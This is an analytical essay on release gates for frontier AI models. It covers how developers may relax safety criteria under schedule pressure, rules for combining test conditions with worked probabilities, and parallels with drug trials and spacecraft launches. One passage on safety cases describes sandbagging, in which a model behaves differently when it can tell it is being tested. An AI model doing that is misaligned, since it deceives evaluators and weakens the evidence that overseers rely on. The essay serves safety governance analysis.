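# Schedule pressure and relaxed safety criteria in frontier AI release decisions

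## What a release gate is and what counts as relaxing it

A release gate is a decision point at which a developer may release an AI model only if certain stated conditions hold. Each condition, or criterion, is a single requirement, such as a test result, a working safeguard or a finished outside review. Many developers of the most capable AI models have published policies that commit them to such gates for models that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale. Meeting several conditions at once is difficult because they come due at different times and some of them lapse. For example, a new version of the model can void last month's test result. The company also usually has a release date in mind. If the conditions rarely hold together, the people in charge may loosen one of them to make the date.

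Companies sometimes change safety criteria for good reasons, and they can loosen a criterion without changing its wording.

### Frontier models and high-risk releases

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. Because the most capable models keep changing, laws use a more stable definition, based partly on thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its duties under Californian and European law, depends on these thresholds, but the company's older in-house policy does not.

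A release is high-risk because of how much harm the model could help cause, not simply because the model is at the frontier, and different documents set very different thresholds for that harm. OpenAI's in-house policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The dollar figures differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and OpenAI works under both. A workable definition of "high-risk" is therefore relative to the developer's own policy, and applies when a model has reached, or may have reached, a level of dangerous ability which that policy singles out.

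### From a capability threshold to a required safeguard

Such a policy is called a frontier safety framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted a framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more later made the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025.

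At their core, most frameworks link capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) to the safeguards that a model at each level must have. For cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm, and derives thresholds from it. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice.

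Staff then test for that ability using a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because an attacker would try to get around refusals. They also give it the best tools available. If the model reaches High, OpenAI requires security controls that meet a set standard, protection against misuse before outsiders get access, and protection against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. A model reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach this level.

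Tests often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it could not rule this out. This is cautious, since doubt triggers the safeguards. But the company also describes the final determination as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, which leaves room for people to favor either conclusion.

### The parts of a gate

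METR lists nine elements that recur across the frameworks. They yield five parts of a typical gate: capability tests, safeguard tests, security for the model's weights, outside review, and sign-off.

Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, but only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, so a weak test can technically satisfy some of them. All twelve provide for safeguards on deployment, but the proof that these work takes different forms. Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. xAI has used numerical limits. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK honesty benchmark.

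Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards. Commitments to outside review are weaker. METR treats outside review as part of accountability, which all twelve frameworks include, but the commitments in that category are often conditional. OpenAI will have third parties evaluate a model if it judges that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In the version of its framework that METR quotes (since replaced), Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review, but it covered procedure, not whether the safety judgments were right.

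Sign-off is the decision whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees this. At Cohere the chief scientist decides, and at Naver the board or its risk committee does. When a chief executive decides, the person who can hold the model back is also responsible for the launch schedule.

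Some frameworks have these parts but do not amount to a gate. METR found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA. A gate can also come earlier than public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from internal use to public release.

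How the conditions combine is a separate choice. An all-must-pass rule blocks the release if any condition is unmet, while other rules allow a strong result on one condition to offset a weak result on another.

The wording of a condition affects how easily someone can loosen it. A company that fails a condition of "fewer than 1 in 20" has to change the number or dispute the count to pass. Many frameworks instead require risk to be at an "acceptable level", and METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its comparison that there is no consensus on what that means. Two honest reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, and a single reviewer's verdict could change when a launch is near.

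### Release windows and where they come from

A release window is the period in which a release is possible or planned, after which the release must wait or loses much of its value. Narrow windows have three sources. The first is a physical limit that no one can change. For example, a spacecraft can leave for Mars on an economical path only during a few weeks roughly every 26 months. The second is an imposed deadline, such as the date by which a drug regulator has to decide on an application. The third is a commercial or competitive date set by the plans of the developer or its rivals, such as a promised launch, a competitor's announcement or a funding round.

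Developers mostly choose AI release windows for commercial or competitive reasons. A finished model will work just as well if it is released a month later, and the law usually doesn't set the date. Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model, so the release date determines the deadline for the paperwork. The developer can therefore move the release date, at some commercial or competitive loss. A contract with a delivery date would be an exception, at least for the safety staff who have to meet it.

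Delaying training, like delaying a release, can reduce a company's lead over its competitors. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had put off the pre-training of its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is half the lead. OpenAI also paused training in 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays the company's statement that the pause set it back competitively, and that it chose to pause without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies have an interest in publicising what they gave up.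 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead, but he gives no amounts.

An AI developer that loosens a release condition to meet a movable date has less of an excuse than a Mars mission with a fixed launch date, because it could have waited a month. The temptation remains, though, because the harm from waiting is near, fairly certain and falls on the company, while any harm from loosening the condition is uncertain, would come later, and would fall largely on other people. Whether the temptation is weaker with a movable date than with a fixed one is an empirical question.

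### Five ways to relax a gate

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June and finds in May that not all the release conditions hold. It has five ways to keep that date. The examples in the table are invented.

| Way of relaxing | What changes | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the threshold | The written pass mark | The policy allowed the model to answer 5% of dangerous biology questions; the developer edits this to 10%. |
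| Reinterpret the result | The reading of a result | The model answers 7%, and reviewers decide that a third of those answers were too vague to count. |
| Shorten the test | The effort behind a result | Outside testers get ten days instead of six weeks to break the misuse filter, and find nothing. |
| Narrow the scope | What the condition covers | The filter fails in long conversations, so the developer applies the condition to single questions only. |
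| Grant a waiver | The effect of an unmet condition | Weight security is unfinished, and the chief executive signs a memo that allows the release anyway. |

The first four produce a relaxed criterion, a condition that has become easier to meet without new evidence that the risk is smaller. With a waiver, the condition stays the same, but someone records that the model does not meet it and decides to go ahead. This makes a waiver the most transparent of the five and the easiest for a later reviewer to find. Reinterpretation and a shortened test are harder to catch because an outsider who compares the old and new versions of the policy will see no change in the text.

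A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. A company that raises this threshold makes its release gate easier to pass, even though the new number may look more demanding. Using "lower the threshold" to mean relaxing the gate can therefore mislead.

Narrowing the scope of a condition is also easy to confuse with narrowing the release. Microsoft's framework, for instance, includes offering a model first to a defined group of trusted users. This limits access, which can lower the risk of misuse without treating a failed test as a pass. In the invented example, the condition is narrower, but the public still gets the whole model, including long conversations.

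Substitute safeguards are also a borderline case. Under the older Anthropic policy that METR quotes, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler than the required ones, provided they gave the same level of assurance. Such a substitution doesn't relax the gate if the assurance really is the same, but it works like a waiver if the two officers merely assert that it is.

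### Revision and relaxation

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, which makes sense because the science of testing these models is young. A change to a condition is therefore not a sign of trouble in itself. Unlike a relaxation, a justified revision rests on new evidence about the risk, and the developer would have made it even without a release date to meet. A relaxed condition is not necessarily dangerous, since the old one may have been too strict, but nobody has shown that it was.

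The evidence has to be about the risk, so a rival's launch, the cost of a delay and the model's general quality do not count. Magic, a small developer of coding models, wrote a rule of this kind into its framework. It may raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that more capable models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk, and its board must approve the change, with input from outside advisers. In the invented case above, the move from 5% to 10% would be a revision if a new study had found that any undergraduate textbook answers half the test questions, and if the developer would have acted on that study in a month without a launch.

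That last "if" is a counterfactual, which no one can observe directly. Indirect signs include whether someone proposed the change before the model failed, whether it applies to every model or only the one awaiting release, and whether the developer looked just as hard for evidence that would have made the condition stricter.

The second requirement guards against selective evidence. People who need a pass tend to look for evidence only where a condition has failed, and to stop looking once they have it, so what they find can be accurate in every detail and still give a false picture. The requirement may still seem too harsh, since a deadline can prompt people to find sound evidence, and a release supported by sound evidence is no more dangerous because it had a deadline. But a change that meets only the first requirement needs a check by someone who has no stake in the release date.

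Some real changes are hard to classify. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of its Preparedness Framework and left them to other policies, citing new criteria for which capabilities to track (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Those criteria give a reason for the change, but they do not show that the risk had fallen or link the change to a launch date.

The timing of a change does not show on its own whether a gate has been relaxed. In the same 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way, just as the company had concluded that Astra might be at that level. But OpenAI had announced the intention more than a year earlier, and it described the safeguards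 it was adopting in the meantime as tougher than before.

A dated record of the old text, the new text and the reason for the change helps most in such cases. In its older policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, with a log of the differences. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The archive in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of a former goal, the date the company set it and its target date. Those goals are for safety work and are not conditions for release, but the same record for release conditions would let an outsider see whether a change came before or after the model failed.

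## Choosing the rule that combines the conditions

Once a developer has chosen its conditions, it needs a rule that combines their results into one decision. The rule can err by holding back a safe model or by releasing an unsafe one. If the tests stay the same, changing the rule to make one error rarer usually makes the other more common. The table compares six rules.

| Rule | The model goes out if | Error it makes more likely | A quiet way to loosen it |
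| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All must pass | Every condition holds | Holding back a safe model | Repeat a failed test until the model passes |
| k of n | At least k of the n conditions hold | Releasing a model with a known fault | Add easy conditions to the list |
| Weighted score | The weighted average of the results reaches a cut-off | Releasing a model with one grave weakness | Choose the weights after seeing the results |
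| Staged release | The conditions for the next step hold each time access widens | Releasing a model whose faults are rare or slow to appear | Count a quiet week as a pass |
| Safety case judged as a whole | The people deciding find the overall argument convincing | Either, depending on who judges and when | Accept a weaker argument than last time |
| Release by default | Nobody entitled to object does so in time | Releasing an unsafe model | Shorten the time for objections |

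Real gates often mix these rules. For some dangers, OpenAI requires several safeguards and all of them must pass, but people judge whether each one is good enough. The number of conditions also varies with the danger. A model rated High in biology needs both security controls and protection against misuse before outsiders get it, while one rated High in AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself) needs only the security controls. Outside AI, spaceflight launch teams and nuclear plant operators also work from lists on which every item must hold.

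### Four tests of one hazard

Suppose a developer runs four independent tests for a single hazard, such as help with making a biological weapon. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. If the model must pass all four, the chances of release are:

- safe model: 0.9⁴ = 65.6%
- unsafe model: 0.3⁴ = 0.8%

If three passes are enough, add the four ways of failing exactly one test:

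- safe model: 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 94.8%
- unsafe model: 0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 = 8.4%

The strict rule holds back about a third of safe models. The looser rule lets most of those through, along with ten times as many unsafe ones.

Which rule is better depends on how common unsafe models are and how bad each kind of error is. Among 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are unsafe, requiring three passes instead of four releases about 262 more safe models and 7.6 more unsafe ones. The looser rule is therefore better only if releasing an unsafe model is less than about 35 times as bad as holding back a safe one. Thousands of deaths would easily exceed that threshold, since a safe model that fails is usually only delayed, but an unsafe release may not cause a disaster. If only one in a hundred did, the disaster would have to be about 3,500 times as bad as a delay for the strict rule to be better.

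The estimate that 0.8% of unsafe models pass the strict gate also assumes that the four tests are independent, but real tests often share a weakness. If all four use the same weak prompts, an unsafe model that passes one test will tend to pass the rest. In the extreme case, every unsafe model that passes one test passes all four, and 30% of unsafe models pass the gate.

### Trying again after a failure

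A rule that requires a model to pass all four tests protects people only if someone counts the attempts. An unsafe model fails a single attempt 99.2% of the time. The chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9919¹⁰, or 92.2%, so it has about a 7.8% chance of passing at least once, close to the 8.4% chance under the three-of-four rule. A developer could therefore reject the three-of-four rule, keep the all-must-pass rule in its policy, and still take on nearly the same risk by trying ten times and publishing the pass.

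| Rule, with the same pass probabilities | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three of four, one attempt | 94.8% | 8.4% |
| All four, one attempt | 65.6% | 0.8% |
| All four, up to three full attempts | 95.9% | 2.4% |
| All four, up to ten full attempts | over 99.9% | 7.8% |
| All four, each failed test repeated once | 96.1% | 6.8% |
| All four, each failed test repeated up to twice | 99.6% | 18.6% |

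A developer that allows up to three full attempts at all four tests releases slightly more safe models than one using the three-of-four rule, and fewer than a third as many unsafe ones, because it collects up to twelve results instead of four. This advantage holds only if the developer fixes the number of attempts beforehand. Repeating only the failed tests is riskier than repeating all four, because the model keeps its lucky passes. One repeat of each failed test lets 6.8% of unsafe models through, compared with 1.6% for a second full attempt.

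These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the others. If a model gives the same answers to the same questions each time, its chance of passing stays at 0.8% however often the test is repeated. If staff adjust the model between attempts so that it does better on that particular test without becoming safer, its chance of passing can rise well above 7.8%. If they repair the fault, they have a new model, and the earlier failures are weaker evidence about it.

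### Four conditions for four hazards

The argument for accepting three passes out of four depends on all four tests measuring the same thing, so that one failure may be bad luck. But many gates cover separate dangers, such as theft of the model's weights, misuse and misalignment. An excellent result on weight security is no evidence that a misuse filter works.

Suppose each of the four conditions covers a different hazard, and a model has a fault in exactly one. It passes the test for that hazard with probability 0.3 and each of the other three with probability 0.9. The three-of-four rule releases this model 80.2% of the time, and in well over half of those releases the test had caught the fault. The all-must-pass rule releases it 21.9% of the time, far more than the 0.8% in the earlier example, because only one of the four tests covers this fault.

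The developer can fix this by being strict across hazards and more tolerant within each one. For example, it could run four tests per hazard and release the model only if it passes at least three for every hazard. A model with one fault would then be released 7.1% of the time and a fully safe one 80.7% of the time. Both figures are better than those for the strict gate with one test per hazard, but this rule requires sixteen tests instead of four.

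Some policies allow deployment if either of two conditions is met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, under which the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the capability thresholds, or if they had passed the existing threshold but the required safeguards were in place. This is reasonable, since a model that can't help someone make a weapon doesn't need a filter to prevent it. But it gives the developer two chances to be wrong. If each route wrongly clears 5% of dangerous models, and the errors are independent, the two together clear nearly 10%. It also gives the people in charge a reason to revisit their assessment of the model's abilities when the safeguards are late.

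### Drug trials that must succeed on every endpoint

The closest statistical parallel comes from drug trials. An endpoint is a measure of what a drug does, such as whether a patient is free of pain after two hours. For some diseases, a drug must improve several features, each measured by a "co-primary" endpoint. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of migraine, where a trial may have to show an effect on both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Trials of combination vaccines typically aim for success against every pathogen the vaccine covers, which closely resembles a gate with a separate condition for each hazard.

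By the usual standard, a drug that has no effect on an endpoint has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on it. Requiring success on two endpoints cannot raise the chance of a false success above 2.5%, because a drug that works on headache but not on nausea still has to pass the nausea test by luck. If the drug works on neither and the endpoints are independent, the chance of it passing both tests is at most 1 in 1,600.

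Under the strict rule, some effective drugs fail. A trial's power is the probability that it succeeds when the drug has an effect of the expected size. If a trial has 80% power on each of two independent endpoints, its power to succeed on both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so it fails to detect an effective drug 36% of the time.

Some people have therefore suggested raising the error level for each endpoint from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07 to make up for the lost power. The FDA calls this "not acceptable" because it may undermine the ability to interpret the drug's effect on each aspect of the disease that matters. A drug that works on only one endpoint would be more likely to pass the other by chance, although a drug that does nothing at all would still almost never pass both. The change would also add little power. By the usual approximation, testing both endpoints at 0.07 raises the joint power from 64%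 to about 70%.

The FDA's remedy is a larger trial. Raising the power to about 90% on each endpoint gives a joint power of 81% and requires roughly a third more patients by the standard formula. The agency also advises against using more than two co-primary endpoints unless they are clinically very important. An AI developer whose gate holds back too many safe models has the same two honest options, which are to test more thoroughly or to drop a nonessential condition before the results are in.

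When success on any one endpoint is enough, false positives become more likely. With ten independent endpoints, a drug that does nothing has about a 22% chance of appearing to help on at least one. The FDA warns that the risk can also rise with a single outcome if researchers analyse it at several time points or doses, or in several subgroups, and count any success. A developer that tries ten settings of a misuse filter and reports the one that passed runs much the same risk.

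The FDA guide also describes a mixed rule, from the American College of Rheumatology's scoring system for rheumatoid arthritis. A patient counts as improved only if they get better on two specific measures and on at least three of five others. A release gate could similarly require a model to meet every condition covering the most serious hazards and a minimum number of the other conditions.

The parallel with drug trials is limited because many capability tests are easier to pass when developers test less. The model passes if testers do not find a dangerous ability, and they are less likely to find one if they cut corners. A drug trial starts from the assumption that the drug does not work, and a small trial usually does not overturn that assumption, so a company that wants approval has to test properly. Treating missing evidence as a failure, or treating a model as dangerous when the tests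 cannot rule out danger, removes part of this difference.

### Weighted scores and what they hide

A weighted score lets a developer use the size of each result, not just whether the model passed. It also lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, which risk managers sometimes accept deliberately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if someone has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. This principle is easier to defend when the risks are of the same kind. It is hard to say, for example, how much security around a model's weights would make up for the model's ability to help with nerve agents.

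Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers mostly judge risks one at a time, and that their frameworks often omit a method for combining them or leave it implicit. They also list as an open question whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For a gate meant to prevent mass casualties, it seems that it should, because good cyber results do not reduce a biological risk that is already too high.

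*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses a security score with three verdicts: 80 or more means ready for production, 65 to 80 means conditional, and anything lower means not recommended. Resistance to one attack, which makes small changes to a model's input so that it gives a wrong answer, accounts for 35% of the score. If each part runs from 0 to 100, a model with no resistance to this attack but perfect scores elsewhere gets exactly 65, which is too low for production but enough for a conditional verdict.

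The same work shows how a fixed tolerance can let a large error pass. It tests AI agents that carry out such audits, and it accepts an agent's figure for each component if it is within 0.10 of the reference value. For one dataset the reference value is 0.0043, so an answer of 0.104, about 24 times as large, would pass. No agent in the evaluation benefited from this, but a margin that is sensible for a value of 0.7 is too wide for a value near zero, and dangerous outcomes often have values near zero.

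*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) aims to keep the convenience of a score without this defect. It rates an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, from 0 to 100 on its behaviour, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. With equal weights, the combined score is the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four ratings. A single low rating reduces this score more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, ratings of 95, 95, 95 and 20 have an ordinary average of 76 and a geometric mean of 64.

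Even 64 may be too generous if the 20 stands for something intolerable, so Bousetouane adds hard blocks. A prohibited use, a critical safety failure or missing compulsory evidence caps the final score below the level at which anyone could approve the agent. This in effect adds an all-must-pass rule to the score. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates the index, and he checks it against failures on unseen tests from the same software, not against harm after release. The logic of the cap does not depend on those checks. But under the cap, a team that needs a pass will argue that its defect is an ordinary weakness and not a hard block.

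Drug regulators have similar concerns about combined measures. Heart-drug trials often count heart attacks, strokes and deaths together as one endpoint. The FDA warns that a drug could reduce the milder events, increase the most serious ones, and still produce a favourable overall result. In RENAAL, a kidney-disease trial, 52% of the first events were a laboratory result, a doubling in the blood level of a substance that signals failing kidneys, and 29% were deaths. The agency therefore says that reviewers should always look at the components. A developer that uses a single safety score can make this possible by publishing the components alongside the total.

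### Releasing in steps

Staged release spreads the decision over time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three gates for AI agents. Staff first replay known failures and allow none to recur. They then test the agent with simulations and attacks, with a cap on the rate of catastrophic events. Finally, they give it a small amount of live traffic, or let it watch live inputs without acting on them, with an automatic return to the old version if it breaks a rule. Each gate has compulsory limits, which are separate from measurements that only help staff improve the agent, and good average performance cannot make up for breaking a compulsory limit.

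They report that many teams working on safety-critical uses follow a rule of thumb that catastrophic events should occur in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. Even if no catastrophic event occurs in testing, a team needs about 3,000 independent runs to rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. An agent with twice the permitted rate has a 55% chance of completing 300 runs without a catastrophic event. A team in a hurry can therefore keep the 0.1% limit in its policy but make it nearly meaningless by shortening the test.

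The live stage is better at finding common faults than rare, severe ones. If one user in a million would use a model to plan a mass killing, a trial with 10,000 users has a 99% chance of including no such person. Withdrawing the model also helps less with the gravest harms. OpenAI tracks a danger in its framework only if, among other things, the harm would be felt immediately or could not be remedied, so rollback would come too late for much of what the gate is meant to prevent. Staging can still help if the developer has vetted the early users, since that lowers the risk during the trial.

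Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make that decision. They cite researchers who suspect that developers may largely lack internal rules for it. A staged release can therefore have its weakest check at the first step, when staff know least about the model.

### Release unless someone objects

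Under a default-release rule, the company releases the model on the planned date unless someone entitled to object does so. Similarly, American drug law lets a company begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the FDA orders a hold. Anthropic's older policy was close to a default-release rule. In the passages that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to proceed, then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before moving forward. Those passages do not require either body to approve, so a member who had doubts would have had to raise them before the company went ahead.

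The alternative is to require approval from an outsider. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could in time authorise the release of high-risk models based on independent tests. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more testing, stronger safeguards or further training.

Even with the same reviewers and evidence, the two approaches can give different results, because an unfinished review delays the release if a regulator has to approve it but lets it go ahead under a default rule. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a serious fault in the time allowed, and an even chance of speaking up if they do. Under the default rule, the faulty model is released 42% of the time. If a tighter schedule halves each reviewer's chance of spotting the fault, that rises to 67%,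 even though the safety conditions haven't changed. Default release is faster and stops a slow reviewer from blocking a safe model indefinitely, but it suits decisions that are easy to reverse.

### Judging the whole case

A safety case can serve as evidence for one condition or as the basis for the entire decision. Ziosi and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used safety cases for particular risks, while some researchers want them to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a set level for as long as a model is in use. OpenAI has since applied the idea to training runs as well as releases. When the entire decision rests on the safety case, neither failing one test nor passing them all is enough to determine the outcome.

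The main argument for judging the whole case is that a checklist contains only what its writers thought of. For example, a model might sandbag, which means behaving differently in tests than in real use. If staff discover after testing that a model can tell when it is being tested, every pass on the checklist still stands, although the results are now much weaker evidence. Someone judging the whole case can take this into account. They can also notice that all four tests relied on the same doubtful assumption, or that the model passed all four only narrowly, which a strict rule treats the same as passing comfortably.

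The argument against relying on overall judgment is that considering more evidence also gives assessors more chances to be persuaded. The developer writes the case, and the people assessing it often know the launch date. OpenAI's standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, leaves them a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 policy, finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for either misuse or misalignment safeguards.

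Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk". Under the new policy, Fortune reported, the company might release even a model presenting a "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. Unlike a fixed ceiling, a broad judgment gives people a reason to bring up competitors, and that argument will sound most persuasive when a rival has just launched something.

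A further, technical objection is that engineers developed safety cases for mature systems whose hazards they understood fairly well. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work, note that the method loses value when risks are numerous, vague or hard to model, and that a case cannot rule out a danger nobody has thought of. A well-organised argument may then make people more confident than the evidence justifies. This objection weakens but does not defeat the main argument for whole-case judgment, because a checklist is no better at covering unknown dangers.

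A developer can keep much of the benefit by using judgment only to block releases. The model must meet every fixed condition, and the people reviewing the whole safety case can still stop the release, but they cannot use the case to excuse a failed condition. Bousetouane's cap works similarly, since a high score cannot raise a blocked agent above the threshold. Combining the methods this way holds back more safe models than either method alone. A condition will also sometimes fail for a reason everyone agrees is trivial, and a waiver handles that better than a generous reading of the safety case.

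## Estimating how often every condition will be met at once

A developer that requires every condition to hold can estimate, before it announces a date, how likely the gate is to open on that date. If the conditions are independent, it multiplies their separate chances. Suppose a gate has six conditions, with the invented chances in the table below. The chance that all six hold on a given date is:

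0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 35.1%

Each of the six conditions is more likely to hold than not, but on any given date there is about a two in three chance that at least one fails. If the release window contains three independent dates, the probability that at least one condition fails on every date is 0.649³, or 27.3%, so the probability that all six are met on at least one date is 73%. The table also gives the probabilities if the developer waives one condition.

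| Condition waived | Chance that it holds | Gate opens on one date | Gate opens at least once in three dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 35% | 73% |
| Weight security | 0.95 | 37% | 75% |
| Monitoring after release | 0.95 | 37% | 75% |
| Outside review | 0.9 | 39% | 77% |
| Misalignment tests | 0.9 | 39% | 77% |
| Cyber safeguards | 0.8 | 44% | 82% |
| Biological misuse filter | 0.6 | 58% | 93% |

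### Why pressure falls on the weakest condition

Waiving the misuse filter raises the chance of release on a given date by 23 percentage points, while waiving weight security raises it by 2. The filter is also the only unmet condition on 36% of the dates when release is blocked, compared with 3% for weight security. People who want to keep a release date will therefore argue mostly about the filter, even if it guards against the worst hazard on the list.

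The filter may also be the most informative condition. Suppose 25 of 100 candidate models are unsafe, and only 5 models fail a given condition. Even if all 5 are unsafe, so are 20 of the 95 that pass, and a pass lowers the probability that a model is unsafe only from 25% to 21%. A condition that 40 models fail can be much more informative. If safe models meet it 75% of the time and unsafe ones 15% of the time, a pass lowers that probability to 6% and a failure raises it to 53%.

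But a condition can also fail often because it is badly designed. If safe and unsafe models both fail it 40% of the time, the result is no evidence of whether a model is safe, and the developer should drop the condition, preferably when no model's release depends on it. The failure rate alone doesn't show whether a condition is badly designed. To find out, the developer has to try the test on models it already knows are safe or unsafe, such as one with the filter deliberately weakened.

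### Conditions that fail together

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the conditions are independent. Without that assumption, the six chances in the table imply only that the chance of meeting every condition at once could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. It is 60% if the other conditions fail only on dates when the filter also fails, and 10% if no two conditions ever fail on the same date, because the six failure rates add up to 90%. Failures might tend to fall on the same dates if one overworked team handles several conditions, or on different dates if that team can meet one condition only by neglecting another.

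Outcomes on different dates can also depend on each other. If the filter has a fault that nobody can repair within the window, it will fail on all three dates. Suppose the filter is sound throughout the window with probability 0.6 and faulty throughout with probability 0.4, while the other conditions vary independently from date to date. The chance of at least one opening is then 56%, compared with 73% if the filter also varied independently. If all six conditions stay the same throughout the window, the chance of an opening is the same with three dates as with one.

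*Use of DES Modeling for Determining Launch Availability for SLS*, by Staton, Cates and colleagues, describes how NASA's weather analysts use historical records instead of multiplying the separate probabilities for each limit. They go through the records interval by interval and mark an interval as a failure if the weather broke at least one limit. The share of failed intervals is their estimate of how often the weather will rule out a launch. This accounts for correlations between conditions, such as the tendency of thunderstorms to bring low cloud. An AI developer could do the same with a log of past release candidates, although it would have far fewer records.

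An estimate also has to cover every condition. Space Launch Delta 45, the US Space Force unit at Cape Canaveral, publishes a "probability of violation" before each launch. According to its *Launch Forecast FAQs*, the figure covers lightning rules and some limits on wind, temperature and rain, but leaves out high-altitude winds, solar activity and recovery conditions. A 20% probability of violation therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of launch, even ignoring faults in the rocket.

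### Lasting and lapsing conditions

A lasting condition stays met once met, as a finished security upgrade normally does, while a lapsing condition can hold today and fail next week. Lasting conditions delay a release only until the slowest one is met, but the release must also wait for a time when all the lapsing conditions hold at once.

All six conditions are much more likely to be met at once if they last than if they can lapse, even when their individual chances are the same. Suppose each condition stays met once it is met, and until then has the chance shown in the table on each date. The probability that all six are in place at once by the third date is then 93%, compared with 73% if they can lapse, and the average wait falls from 2.8 dates to 2.0. Over three dates, making the conditions last therefore helps about as much as waiving the misuse filter would, without giving up any protection.

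*Space Weather Support to Launch* (Winters, 2015) describes a September 2001 launch from Kodiak Island, Alaska, that depended on conditions that could lapse after being met. Wind gusts of 45 knots stopped the launch on 21 September, a broken radar stopped it on the 22nd, and thick, low cloud stopped it on the 23rd. The weather looked promising on the 24th until a solar flare erupted, and its radiation could have damaged the electronics. The rocket launched on the 29th.

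A new model version can void a finished evaluation, so a condition that would otherwise stay met can lapse. Suppose a full round of tests takes six weeks, and each week there is a one-in-five chance of a new version that voids the work so far. The developer will need 14 weeks on average to complete an uninterrupted round. A three-week round would take just under five. Halving the length of the tests cuts the average wait by about two-thirds, so the developer will be strongly tempted to shorten them.

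Repairs cause the same problem. If the model fails on misuse and engineers retrain it, its earlier passes on the other conditions apply only to the old version. The developer can freeze the model during testing, but then it must also delay safety improvements. It can instead decide beforehand which changes are too small to invalidate a result, but people under schedule pressure will then want to classify large changes as small.

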